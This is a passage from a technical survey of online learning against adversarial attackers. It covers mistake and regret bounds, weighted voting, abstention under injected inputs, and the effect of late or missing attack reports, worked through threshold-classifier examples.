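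In the lower-bound construction, every ordered part contains a single set, so k is 1,023. Not knowing which perturbations are allowed therefore does hurt the learner, through k. By the same reasoning, if one of the k prepared predictors is exactly robustly correct, halving over them allows at most ⌊log₂ k⌋ successful attacks, which is nine for k = 1,023.

On the real line, there may be no finite k that is enough. Lechner and colleagues place a positive input at −3 and a negative one at 3, and let the attacker move inputs on the left by less than a and inputs on the right by less than b. If a + b = 6, only the threshold at a − 3 is robustly correct. Finding it means identifying a real number exactly, which no finite number of oracle queries is guaranteed to do, even though the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1.

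### Letting the classifier abstain

The same example becomes easy if the classifier may decline to label an altered input. In Lechner and colleagues' version, abstaining counts as an error only on clean inputs. The learner prepares one predictor for an attacker who can move only inputs on the left, and another for one who can move only inputs on the right. It gives a label where the two agree and abstains elsewhere. It needs no oracle and does not determine a or b.

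This extends to any family with k ordered parts if H has finite VC dimension, but the learner then needs about k² times as many clean examples. For some classes, the learner needs no information about U. It keeps every predictor in H that fits the clean sample and gives a label only when they all agree. If U(x) always contains x, the robustly correct h* is one of these predictors, so a unanimous label is h*'s label and is correct on every alteration the attacker is allowed to make.

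The learner could still abstain on too many clean inputs. Lechner and colleagues control this with the disagreement coefficient θ. If we consider all predictors in H that differ from h* on at most a share r of clean inputs, at least one of them differs from h* on at most a share θr of clean inputs. For thresholds, θ is at most 2, because the predictors close to h* lie just to its left or just to its right. When θ and the VC dimension d are finite, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))(θ/ε)² clean examples are enough to keep the abstention rate on clean inputs below ε, for every perturbation set that leaves the data realizable.

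If 100 is positive and 900 is negative, this learner labels everything up to 100 positive and everything from 900 upwards negative, and abstains on the 799 points in between. No attacker can make it give a wrong label, but any attacker who can move an input into that gap, even by shifting it one place, can stop the learner from answering.

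## What if no predictor in the class withstands every attack?

Halving and the SOA rely on some h* in H that classifies every altered input correctly. If h* misclassifies the altered input in even one successful attack, the learner permanently discards h*.

Suppose again that the class is the 1,024 thresholds, and that the attacker can normally turn 100 into any point up to 600, and 900 into any point from 601 up. In one round only, it can also turn 900 into 550. The first success, at 513, leaves h_513 to h_1024, and the learner deploys h_768. The attacker then turns 900 into 550, whose true label is negative. The learner errs and discards every threshold from h_550 up, including h_600. Only the 37 thresholds from h_513 to h_549 remain, and they all label 580 negative. The next time the clean input is 100, the attacker presents 580, and the learner discards all 37.

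Halving has no rule for an empty version space. If the learner keeps its last predictor, h_531, the attacker can succeed in about half of all later rounds, although h_600 would have made one error in total.

The simplest fix is to start again with all 1,024 thresholds whenever none are left, as in the phases of the previous section. By the same counting argument, if h_600 errs ten times, the learner errs at most 120 times. A learner can do much better by never discarding a threshold.

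### Lowering weights instead of discarding

The previous section used Weighted Majority to combine 16 candidate perturbation sets, but the algorithm also works directly on the predictors in a finite H. The learner again deploys the weighted vote. After a successful attack, it multiplies the weight of each predictor that mislabelled z_t by a fixed number η between 0 and 1. The previous section used η = 1/2, and setting η = 0 gives the halving algorithm.

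No learner can promise a fixed total if every predictor in H keeps failing, so the guarantee has to compare the learner with the best predictor in H. Let OPT be the number of rounds in which the best predictor is not robustly correct:

OPT = min_{h∈H} Σ_{t=1}^{T} sup_{z∈U(x_t)} 1[h(z) ≠ y_t].

Lemma 19 of Montasser and colleagues bounds the learner's errors M in terms of OPT. The proof is the argument for the 16 candidates with a general η. Each error cuts the total weight, which starts at |H|, to at most (1 + η)/2 of its previous value. The best predictor h* loses weight only when it mislabels z_t, which can happen in at most OPT rounds. Comparing its weight with the total gives

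η^OPT ≤ |H|·((1 + η)/2)^M.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ a·OPT + b·ln |H|, where a = ln(1/η)/ln(2/(1 + η)) and b = 1/ln(2/(1 + η)).

For η = 1/2, a is about 2.41 and b about 3.48. With 1,024 thresholds and OPT = 10, the cap is 48, compared with 120 for restarting. The best η depends on how often h* fails.

| η | a | b | Cap if OPT = 0 | OPT = 10 | OPT = 100 | OPT = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
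| 0 (halving) | infinite | 1.44 | 10 | none | none | none |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 2.13 | 14 | 44 | 309 | 2,964 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 3.48 | 24 | 48 | 265 | 2,433 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 19.50 | 135 | 155 | 340 | 2,189 |

A small η sharply reduces a predictor's influence after each error, which works well if h* is nearly perfect. With a large η, h* loses less influence when it fails, but bad predictors also stay influential for longer.

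The lemma also has a tuned version, which sets 1 − η to the smaller of 2 ln|H|/T and 1/2 and claims

M ≤ 2·OPT + 4√(OPT · ln |H|).

This can't be right when OPT = 0, because it would allow no errors, and an adversary can force ten errors on the 1,024 thresholds even if one of them is perfect. The printed η is also unsuitable for long runs, because it is so close to 1 that b·ln|H| is almost T, which makes the cap about as large as the number of rounds.

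The inequality itself is correct for a different η, provided OPT is large enough. Write δ = 1 − η. For δ up to 1/2, the two estimates in the proof, ln(1/η) ≤ δ + δ² and ln(2/(1 + η)) ≥ δ/2, give

M ≤ 2(1 + δ)·OPT + (2/δ)·ln |H|.

Setting δ = √(ln|H|/OPT) turns this into the printed bound. Since δ can be at most 1/2, OPT must be at least 4 ln|H|, which means at least 28 for the 1,024 thresholds. The learner has to choose η in advance, so it needs an estimate of OPT. An upper limit K is enough, and K then replaces OPT under the square root. If OPT is likely to be small, η = 1/2 is a reasonable choice.

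### From the lemma to successful attacks

In Lemma 19, a perfect attack oracle checks the vote in every round, so M counts every round in which the vote was vulnerable. But in the proof, the weights change only after the learner receives a z_t that fools it. If an attacker overlooks a weakness, the weights stay the same and M does not rise. The inequality therefore also limits the number of successful attacks by an imperfect or adaptive attacker, and the learner needs neither the clean input nor U.

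This last step is derived from the proof, but Montasser and colleagues do not claim it as a result. Their paper lists extending attack bounds to the agnostic setting as an open problem. The derivation leaves room for improvement because its leading factor is always above 2.

The argument proves a slightly stronger bound than the lemma. The weight of h* falls only when an attack that fooled the learner would also have fooled h*, so the number of such rounds can replace OPT in the bound. In the opening example there is one such round, so with η = 1/2 the attacker can succeed at most 26 times, whereas under halving there was no limit.

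The total number of successful attacks stays finite only if the best predictor, h*, fails finitely often. If clean inputs come from a distribution D on which even h* has a robust risk of 1%, OPT grows with the number of rounds. After a million rounds, OPT is about 10,000, and the tuned bound allows about 21,050 successful attacks on the 1,024 thresholds. The guarantee then limits the rate of successful attacks to roughly twice the robust risk of h*.

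### Why the factor is two

No deterministic learner can avoid the factor of 2 if an adversary controls the labels. Suppose H contains only two predictors, one that labels everything positive and one that labels everything negative. The adversary can contradict the learner 2k + 1 times in a row, and one of the two predictors is wrong in at most k of those rounds.

Filmus and colleagues found the best possible bound for every class when the best predictor makes at most k errors. They use Littlestone trees in which each path may disagree with its predictor up to k times. The depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind is the optimal deterministic mistake bound. For a class of Littlestone dimension d it equals 2k, plus a term of order d, plus at most a term of order √(kd). A learner with hidden coin tosses can reduce the leading term to k, and its optimal expected number of errors is

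k + Θ(√(kd) + d),

where Θ means "of the same order as".

The difference between k and 2k mistakes can determine whether a guarantee is useful. If h* errs in a quarter of all rounds, a deterministic learner may err in half of them, no better than a coin toss, while the randomised learner's error rate approaches a quarter. For the same reason, only randomised learners can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. As before, this advantage disappears if the attacker sees which predictor the learner has drawn.

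### Infinite classes

Weighted Majority gives every predictor a starting weight of 1, so it needs a finite list. For an infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension d, Montasser and colleagues replace the predictors with simulated experts, a technique Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz developed in 2009.

Each expert runs its own copy of the SOA and has a fixed list of at most d rounds. It predicts what its SOA predicts, except in the listed rounds, where it predicts the opposite, and it updates its SOA as if its own predictions were the true labels. For any h in H, the SOA would err at most d times if it received the same inputs with h's labels. The expert whose list consists of exactly the rounds of those errors makes the same predictions as h in every round. So for any sequence of inputs, one of the experts matches the best predictor in H, and the weights favour it without anyone having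 to identify it.

Over T rounds there are at most (eT/d)^d such experts when T is at least d. For d = 5 and a million rounds, the logarithm of (eT/d)^d is about 66. With η = 1/2 and OPT = 10, the cap is then 253. The cap grows with log T, so it does not limit the total over an endless run.

The bound no longer depends on T if the lists refer to the first, second or third success instead of to rounds, which is possible since the right expert only has to imitate h* on the inputs of successful attacks. If the lists cover the first 93 successes, there are few enough experts that the bound is about 92.3, so a 93rd success is impossible. The cap of 92 therefore holds however long the run lasts. This too is a derivation, but it fits the results of Filmus and colleagues, whose bounds do not contain T either.

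### Regret when the learner knows U

These experts don't help if lit(H) is infinite. A learner who knows U and sees each clean input afterwards can instead use L_U(H), the dimension from the previous section, which is often much smaller. For this setting, Ashkezari defines regret as the learner's number of errors minus OPT.

Ashkezari's learner has expected regret of order at most √(T · L_U(H) · log T). It again uses experts with lists of rounds, but here an expert updates its version space only in the rounds on its list. A conservative learner trained only on the rounds in which h* is robustly correct would make at most L_U(H) errors, and one expert's list contains exactly the rounds with those errors. That expert may also be wrong in all OPT remaining rounds, so it makes at most OPT + L_U(H) errors. There are about T^{L_U(H)} experts, and drawing one at random according to its weight adds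 an error term of order √(T · L_U(H) · log T).

In the previous section's example with all functions on an infinite set, lit(H) is infinite but L_U(H) is 1, so regret of order √(T log T) is possible.

No learner can guarantee regret below order √(T · L_U(H)). The proof follows the one for ordinary online learning. The adversary walks down a tree of pairs, spends an equal share of the rounds at each node, and flips a fair coin each round to choose the true input and label. The learner errs half the time on average, while the best predictor in the class gets the more common label right at each node. With L_U(H) = 1 and a million rounds, the more common label comes up about 500,400 times on average, so the learner's expected regret is about 400.

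The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(log T), which is about 3.7 for a million rounds. Researchers have closed the same gap for ordinary online learning, but Ashkezari leaves it open here.

### What would the attacker have done to h*?

Suppose the learner deploys h_300 and the attacker presents 450, whose true label is positive. h_600 labels 450 correctly, but if the learner had deployed h_600, the attacker would have had no reason to choose 450. Counting the errors of h_600 on the recorded inputs therefore shows only how well it performs against attacks on other predictors.

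OPT avoids this mistake by counting every clean pair on which some allowed alteration would fool h*. When clean pairs come from D, the learner's behaviour can't affect this count. However, OPT can overstate how many mistakes h* would have made, since a real attacker might not have found or used those alterations. A learner can therefore have no regret in Ashkezari's sense and still do far worse than h* would have done in its place.

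Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to measure the real difference. Let f_t(h_1, …, h_t) be the learner's loss in round t after it has deployed h_1 to h_t. Then

policy regret = E[Σ_{t=1}^{T} f_t(h_1, …, h_t)] − min_{h∈H} Σ_{t=1}^{T} f_t(h, …, h).

The second sum replays the whole history with h in every round, including the attacker's reactions to h. Standard regret in this literature substitutes h in one round at a time and keeps the earlier predictors in place, which no learner could do in every round. A learner can lower its standard regret by provoking the attacker into responses that hurt every alternative equally. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* states that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive attacker.

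No learner can guarantee low policy regret in general. In the overlapping example from the start, 100 and 900 each occur with probability one half, and the attacker can change 100 to any point up to 600 and 900 to any point from 590 up. Suppose the attacker presents 595 in every round from then on if the learner's first predictor is h_512, and otherwise never alters anything. A learner who starts with h_512 errs in about half of all rounds, whatever it does later. OPT is also about half of all rounds, so the learner's regret against OPT is close to zero. But if the learner had deployed h_600 throughout, it would have made no errors. Arora and colleagues use the same kind of adversary to prove that every learner can face policy regret proportional to T. A spammer who gives up for good if the first few messages fail behaves similarly.

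The outlook is better if the attacker reacts only to the last m predictors. Arora and colleagues let the learner keep each predictor for a batch of τ rounds and update once per batch, using the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the attacker reacts as if that predictor had always been there. If the original algorithm has standard regret R(J) over J rounds and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

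τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

When R(J) is of order √J, a good choice of τ makes this of order T^(2/3). Batching is awkward for a spam filter, because the attacker can repeat a successful message until the batch ends.

An attacker who looks only at the current predictor and the current clean input has m = 0, which *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) treats as equivalent to an oblivious adversary. The two kinds of regret then coincide, so the learner doesn't need batches. It can use EXP3, an algorithm that chooses among k options and learns only the loss of the option it chose. Its regret is at most √(7Tk ln k). For 1,024 thresholds and a million rounds, that bound is about 223,000 more errors than the best threshold would have made if used throughout. The bound is so large because it contains k itself and not just ln k, since the learner can't learn from a successful attack on one threshold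 how the attacker would have treated the other 1,023.

### A benchmark with room to spare

For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and no learner can guarantee low regret against the best threshold. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, get around this by demanding more of the benchmark. They study ordinary online learning, where the learner predicts the label of the input x_t that it sees. Their benchmark counts an error for h unless h gives the right label everywhere within distance γ of x_t:

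OPT_γ = min_{h∈H} Σ_{t=1}^{T} max_{z: ‖z−x_t‖≤γ} 1[h(z) ≠ y_t].

For a class of VC dimension d, their learner's expected number of errors is at most

OPT_γ + √(T · d · ln(eC/d)),

where C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover all possible inputs.

The learner uses the centres of those balls as a finite grid. It replaces each input with a grid point at most γ away, then predicts with an expert drawn at random according to weights that fall after errors. H can label the grid in at most (eC/d)^d different ways, so the list of experts is finite. If h is right everywhere within γ of x_t, it is also right at the grid point, so OPT_γ already includes any error that the rounding could cause.

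For thresholds with γ = 0.001, 500 balls cover the interval, and the extra term is about 2,690 errors in a million rounds. Making γ a hundred times smaller raises it only to about 3,440. If the value of γ that suits the data is unknown, the learner can run versions for many values and weight them, which adds slightly to the extra term.

In the attack protocol, the learner sees the input z_t, so the benchmark must withstand both the attacker's alteration and a further shift of γ. If some predictor in H always does, halving over the labellings of the grid allows at most d · log₂(eC/d) successful attacks, by the same argument as for any finite class. The earlier example of thresholds with a known gap between the labels is a special case.

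Requiring extra room weakens the guarantee. Suppose only the threshold 0.6 is robustly correct, and the attacker always presents points within γ of 0.6, which are the points an attacker would choose. Then OPT is zero, but that threshold has an error in every round under OPT_γ, so the bound is useless.

The bound also depends on the size of the input space, through C. In an n-dimensional unit ball, ln C can be as large as n · ln(1 + 2/γ). For linear classifiers through the origin in 100 dimensions, with γ = 0.1, the extra term can reach about 173,000 errors over a million rounds. A separate analysis for linear classifiers reduces it to about 17,400, but Montasser and colleagues' 2025 lower bound shows that some classes require both the VC dimension and ln C under the square root.

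The general method could also take too much computation, since it could need a list of about e^30,000 experts in the 100-dimensional example. The paper leaves efficient versions to future work. The perceptron is fast, and its corresponding bound for the same example is 10,000 errors, but its benchmark is the hinge loss, which grows with the distance by which a classifier is wrong. An input at distance 1 on the wrong side of the boundary adds 11 to the hinge loss but 1 to OPT_γ.

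## Does it help if the learner may decline to answer?

An attacker can make any learner keep making mistakes forever on thresholds between 0 and 1 if the learner has to label every input. A learner that may decline doesn't have to guess, but it could avoid all mistakes by never answering. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) prevent this by penalizing the learner for declining ordinary inputs but not for declining the attacker's.

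### The injection model

At the start, the attacker picks a distribution D over inputs and a predictor h* in H that supplies every true label. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input, before seeing what the clean input would be.
2. If the attacker injects, z_t can be any input at all. Otherwise z_t is a fresh random draw from D.
3. The learner sees z_t, without knowing where it came from, and either predicts a label or abstains.
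4. The learner finds out the true label h*(z_t).

The attacker may inject as many inputs as it likes, but their labels are always correct. The combined error over T rounds is

Σ_{t=1}^{T} 1[the learner predicts a wrong label] + Σ_{t=1}^{T} 1[z_t is clean and the learner abstains].

The learner's error counts mistakes in every round but abstentions only on clean inputs. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can't calculate this error, because nobody reveals which inputs were clean.

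### Thresholds without mistakes

Suppose the true threshold is 0.6, and the learner knows that 0.5 is positive and 0.7 is negative. The thresholds consistent with both labels disagree only about points in the gap between 0.5 and 0.7. The simplest learner abstains inside the gap. It never makes a mistake, like the learner of Lechner and colleagues, which answers only when all remaining predictors agree. If an attacker presents 0.595, the learner abstains without penalty, and the label then narrows the gap.

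Clean inputs sometimes fall into the gap too. Once i clean inputs have arrived, only the highest positive and the lowest negative among them can lie in the gap left by the others. Injected inputs can only make that gap narrower. Since the clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the latest is one of those two with probability at most 2/i. (Goel and colleagues print 1/i here, and Heinzler gives the correct figure.) Adding these probabilities over T rounds gives about 2 ln T abstentions on clean inputs, or 28 in a million rounds, however many inputs the attacker injects. If a deterministic learner had to answer, the attacker could make it err in all million rounds.

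This simple learner fails on slightly richer classes. Let H contain every interval on the line, labeling the points inside positive, and suppose all inputs so far have been negative. A tiny interval around the next new input would fit all the known labels, so the learner abstains, and may keep abstaining indefinitely. It would do better to risk answering "negative", because a mistake would reveal where the interval is.

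### When is a mistake worth risking?

To decide when to take that risk, a learner needs to measure how much it would learn from a mistake. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, do this for a learner who knows D. For a version space V, let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k random draws from D, with ρ_0(V) = 1 as long as V is not empty. For a class of VC dimension d, their measure of uncertainty is

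Θ(V) = Σ_{k=0}^{d} β^k ρ_k(V),

where β is a positive number that the operator chooses. In each round, the learner does the following.

1. It splits V into V⁺, the predictors that label z_t positive, and V⁻, those that label it negative.
2. It computes Θ(V⁺) and Θ(V⁻).
3. If both are above ¾Θ(V), it abstains.
4. Otherwise it predicts the label whose set has the larger Θ.
5. After a mistake, it keeps only the predictors that gave the right label. In all other cases it leaves V unchanged.

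For thresholds with D uniform on the interval, a gap of width w gives ρ_1 = w. Thresholds shatter no pair of points, so Θ = 1 + βw. With β = 200, the rule works out as follows.

| Width of the gap | What the learner does with an input inside it |
|---|---|
| above 0.005 | always predicts |
| between 0.0017 and 0.005 | predicts near the ends, abstains near the middle |
| below 0.0017 | always abstains |

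The learner starts out like the halving algorithm, and every mistake at least halves the gap. After at most ten mistakes the gap is below 0.0017, and no further attack can succeed. The drawback is that the learner may abstain on up to 0.5% of clean inputs indefinitely.

The proof for a general class treats mistakes and abstentions separately. Θ(V) starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and can't fall below 1 while V contains h*. Each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, so

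number of mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

For abstentions, take any k inputs. If V⁺ and V⁻ both shatter them, then V shatters them together with z_t. If only one of the two sets shatters them, V still does. Weighting by β^k and averaging over random inputs gives

Θ(V⁺) + Θ(V⁻) ≤ Θ(V) + E(z_t),

where E(z_t) is the sum over k of β^k times the probability that V shatters z_t together with k random draws. When the learner abstains, the left side is above 1.5Θ(V), so E(z_t) is above half of Θ(V). But a clean z_t is itself a random draw, so the average of E(z_t) is Σ β^k ρ_{k+1}(V), which is at most Θ(V)/β. A non-negative quantity exceeds β/2 times its average with probability at most 2/β. The learner therefore abstains on a clean input with at most that probability.

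The mistake bound does not depend on the number of rounds. For a fixed β, it therefore limits the number of successful attacks even in an endless run, and even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With β = 200 and VC dimension 10, the attacker can succeed at most 184 times, provided the operator accepts abstentions on up to 1% of clean inputs. The learner also uses only the labels of its own mistakes, so it needs no feedback after it abstains.

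Finite VC dimension is enough here because the learner only has to answer when a mistake would substantially reduce Θ. If it had to answer every time, the attacker could follow a Littlestone tree of any depth. Θ depends only on sets of random inputs that V can label in every possible way, and no such set has more than d members. The attacker can still present hard inputs forever, but the learner declines any on which a mistake would reduce Θ by less than a quarter.

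An operator can limit the total number of abstentions on clean inputs, not just their rate, by setting β = T. The learner then makes order d log T mistakes and on average at most two such abstentions. The original algorithm of Goel and colleagues uses one ρ_k at a time, from k = d downward. The mistakes allowed at each level add up to order d² log T, with at most 6d abstentions on clean inputs. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the newer bound is about 480 mistakes, compared with about 1,400 for d² ln T.

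### The price of not knowing the distribution

Operators rarely know D, and they can't simply estimate it from past inputs, because the attacker may have injected most of them. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that not knowing D can force a combined error of order √T, even at VC dimension 1.

Their hard class is built on a tree. For a million rounds, each node has 1,000 children, and each predictor labels as positive only the nodes on one path down from the root. The rounds form 1,000 blocks. In the first block, the inputs are random children of the root, and exactly one of the root's children is on the true path. The second block uses the children of that positive node, and so on. One block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, and the attacker injects the rest. The inputs and labels don't reveal which block is clean.

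When a new child appears before the learner has seen the positive one, the best guess is "negative", which is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. Abstaining counts as one error if the block is clean, which has probability 1/1,000. Each block has about 430 such rounds on average, so the expected combined error is at least about 430, whatever the learner does. A learner that knew D could recognise the clean block, and the previous algorithm would make at most 48 mistakes and abstain on about two clean inputs.

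### Evidence that an attacker can't cancel

For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues had already found a learner whose error is of order √(T log T), close to this lower bound. For axis-aligned rectangles in d dimensions, their error bound is of order d√(T log T). Edelman and Goel explain both results through robust witnesses, which are small sets of labelled examples that support the right label for another input, whatever correctly labelled inputs the attacker adds.

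An earlier input is called live if every node known to be positive lies on the path from the root of the tree to that input. When a new node z arrives and its label is uncertain, the learner counts how many live inputs would stop being live if z were positive. If the count is at least α, it predicts "negative"; otherwise it abstains. Each mistake therefore removes at least α live inputs, and each round adds at most one, so the learner makes at most T/α mistakes over T rounds.

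Suppose x and x′ are clean negative inputs, and the true path turns away from x first and from x′ further down. Then x′ is a robust witness for x. If x were positive, x′ would no longer be live, so the learner counts x′ before it answers "negative" on x. The attacker might try to prevent this by injecting a positive node. If the node lies above the point where the path turns away from x, x′ is still live. If it lies below that point, it proves that x is negative, so the learner can answer with certainty.

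Only about α of the clean inputs can have too few witnesses. By the same ranking argument as for thresholds, the number of clean inputs on which the learner abstains is of order α log T. Setting α = √(T/log T) balances these abstentions against the mistakes. Other classes may need larger witnesses. For straight lines in the plane, Edelman and Goel use pairs of examples and get an error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

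For general classes, the results depend on whether the attacker adapts. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first bound for every class of finite VC dimension d against an attacker who fixes all injections in advance. That bound is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms and factors of d. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the bound to order √(dT) and proved that no learner can do better on every class. Their learner adds up weights for the sets of past inputs whose labels are still open. It doesn't use the fraction of sets that are open, because an attacker could lower that fraction by injecting many copies of one input.

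Blanchard and colleagues' bound against adaptive attackers requires an extra condition on the class. Linear classifiers in p dimensions satisfy it, but the bound for them includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. Even with p = 2, p⁵(ln T)⁵ is about 16 million when T is a million, so the bound is useless for runs of that length. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension has a useful bound against adaptive attackers.

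### Injected inputs and altered ones

In the attack protocol of the earlier sections, the attacker sees a clean input x and replaces it with a member of its perturbation set U(x). The injection model has no perturbation set, so the attacker can present any input, but it must decide whether to inject before seeing the clean input. Otherwise, the attacker could choose which clean inputs reach the learner unaltered.

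Suppose D is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.6, and the attacker can turn any input into any other with the same label. The attacker leaves an input unaltered only if it is less than 0.001 above the highest positive that the learner has seen. It turns all other positive inputs into 0 and all other negative ones into 1, and the learner learns nothing new from these. About one input in 1,000 then arrives unaltered, and each narrows the gap by about 0.0005. In a million rounds, the learner that abstains inside the gap declines about 1,000 unaltered inputs, compared with 28 in the injection model.

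The two models also differ in how they penalize abstentions. A spam message exists only because of the attacker, so declining to classify it need not hurt a legitimate user. But a car still has to obey a traffic sign with a sticker on it, and declining to read the sign leaves the car without an answer. The learner is not penalized for this if abstentions count only on unaltered inputs, as they also do for Lechner and colleagues.

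When the learner abstains, something else must decide how to handle the input. Yu and Blanchard suggest a cautious default rule for content moderation and human review for medical diagnosis. Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which abstaining on an attacker's input really has no penalty. A processor can guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early. If it abstains, it waits for the actual result, as it would without guessing.

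Abstentions can create a lot of work for human reviewers. With thresholds, an attacker can present a new point in the gap in every round and cause a million abstentions, none of which count towards the combined error. Reviewing them at one minute each would take almost 17,000 hours. A default answer avoids that work but brings back the original problem. If a spam filter delivers every message that it declines to classify, it in effect labels those messages legitimate, and every spam message among them is a successful attack.

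## What if successful attacks are reported late, rarely or wrongly?

The cap of lit(H) successful attacks assumes that the learner finds out the true label after each success, before the next input arrives. Ashkezari's learner also sees the clean input. Real operators usually get less information than the cap assumes. For example, users report spam hours later or not at all, and some of their reports are wrong.

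The examples below again use halving, a conservative learner with a mistake bound of 10 on the 1,024 thresholds. Unless stated otherwise, D always produces the input 100 with a positive label, and the attacker can change that input to any point, so only h_1024 is robustly correct.

### Late reports

If every report arrives d rounds late, a success in round t can't change the predictor before round t + d + 1. The attacker can therefore repeat a successful input d times and succeed each time. With d = 99, it presents 513 in each of the first 100 rounds, and h_512 gets it wrong every time. The learner then deploys h_768, and the attacker presents 769 in each of the next 100 rounds. Ten such inputs give 1,000 successes.

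No attacker can do better than that. When a report arrives, the learner checks whether its current predictor mislabels the reported input, and updates only if it does. Each update then corresponds to an ordinary mistake, so a learner B makes at most M(B, H) updates. After the first success against a predictor, that predictor stays in use for at most d more rounds, so it suffers at most d + 1 successes in total. Therefore

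number of successful attacks ≤ (d + 1) · M(B, H),

which is (d + 1) · lit(H) for the SOA. This is a derivation and not a published result about attacks, but the literature on delayed feedback contains the same number. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002. It runs d + 1 separate copies of a learner in rotation, so each copy has received its last report by the time its next turn comes. If one copy errs at most 10 times, 100 copies err at most 1,000 times. The copies share nothing and each has to find the threshold for itself, whereas the conservative learner needs only one copy.

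In general, a better learner could at most halve this figure. An adversary who chooses inputs and labels freely can follow a path down a Littlestone tree, present each node's input d + 1 times, and pick its label by a coin toss. The learner gets no information about that label until all d + 1 rounds are over, so on average it errs in half of them. For d = 99 and lit(H) = 10, that is an average of 500 errors. Weinberger and Ordentlich's proof that their method is optimal also uses a sequence that changes only once every d + 1 rounds.

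The closest published comparison is *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* (Mesterharm, 2005), which studies delay in the mistake-bound model and treats adversarial and random inputs separately. *Improving on-line learning* (Mesterharm, 2007) adds lower bounds showing that the methods are close to optimal. As Joulani and colleagues summarise these results, delay multiplies the loss when an adversary picks the inputs but only adds to it when the inputs are random. The attack protocol is an adversarial case, because the attacker picks the inputs the learner has to classify.

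The delays can vary. If at most g successes are ever waiting to be reported at the same time, an attacker can succeed at most g + 1 times against each predictor, because all the earlier successes against it must still be unreported when the last one occurs. The same reasoning applies to attacks launched together. If a spammer can send 5,000 messages before the provider updates its filter, the cap is 50,000.

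*Sharp bounds on the price of bandit feedback for several models* (Feng, Geneson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a harsher kind of batch, in which an adversary presents r inputs per round and tells the learner only whether all r answers are right. A learner that fails doesn't know which answers were wrong. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson and Tang, 2024) lowered one of the upper bounds for such batches by a factor of r, so its leading term now matches the lower bound's. A provider who receives complaints about individual messages has more information than this learner.

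### Missed attacks

Some reports never arrive. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) points out that the guarantee for rotating copies depends on the longest delay, so it becomes very weak if feedback from even one round is missing. A conservative learner is less fragile because it updates after the next reported success, so each lost report adds at most one success to the total.

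Now suppose operators detect each success with probability p, whatever the attacker presents and whatever happened before. The learner updates after each detected success, so there can be at most M(B, H) of them. On average, operators detect a fraction p of all successes. It follows that

expected number of successful attacks ≤ M(B, H)/p,

or lit(H)/p for the SOA. With a cap of 10 and p = 0.1, that is 100. This too is a derivation. It limits only the average, and in an unlucky run the total can be much higher. If the attacker repeats each successful point until somebody notices, it has about a 6% chance of succeeding more than 150 times.

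When reports are both rare and late, the two losses add rather than multiply. Against each predictor, the attacker succeeds 1/p times on average until the first detection, then at most d more times before the report arrives. The expected total is therefore at most M(B, H) · (1/p + d), which is 1,090 for p = 0.1 and d = 99.

The assumption that p doesn't depend on the attacker's choice is essential. Suppose operators detect every success at 1,023 of the 1,024 points but none at point 513. An attacker facing h_512 can then present 513 forever, and the learner never changes. The p in the formula therefore has to be the detection probability of the least visible attack available, not an average over past attacks. A fraudster who targets people who never read their bank statements can push p close to zero.

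Random inspection sets a minimum value for p. If the operator checks a random 1% of all inputs, and the attacker can't predict or influence which ones, then p is at least 0.01 for every attack and the expected total is at most 1,000. However, somebody has to label 10,000 inputs in every million, most of them harmless.

### Labels that appear after only one prediction

Sometimes a learner sees the true label only when it makes a particular prediction. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter whose users seldom check the mail it has marked as spam. The provider hears about spam that got through, but seldom about legitimate mail that it blocked. They also describe a prisoner who is kept in prison because they are predicted to reoffend, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The name "apple tasting" refers to having to bite into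 an apple to find out whether it is good.

With apple-tasting feedback, the learner sees the true label only after it accepts an input (predicts positive), not after it rejects one (predicts negative). A spam filter, for example, gets reports of the spam it lets through but not of the good mail it rejects. These unseen wrong rejections can make the number of errors unbounded. One example is the class of predictors that each accept one whole number and reject all others. With full feedback, a learner that starts by rejecting everything makes at most one error on this class. With apple-tasting feedback, the same learner can keep rejecting the one good number forever. If each predictor instead rejects one number and accepts all others, the learner can accept everything until its first error, which it always sees. Both classes have Littlestone dimension 1.

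The obvious remedy is to accept now and then when the learner would rather reject. Take a learner that, with full feedback, makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. Whenever it wants to reject, let it accept with a small probability q instead. It then takes about 1/q wrong rejections to discover each of the M₋ errors, and the checks themselves cause at most qT wrong acceptances in T rounds. The best q gives an expected total of at most

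M₊ + 2√(T · M₋),

a bound that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved in 2000. The checks do the same work as random inspection, except that here every check on a bad input is itself an error.

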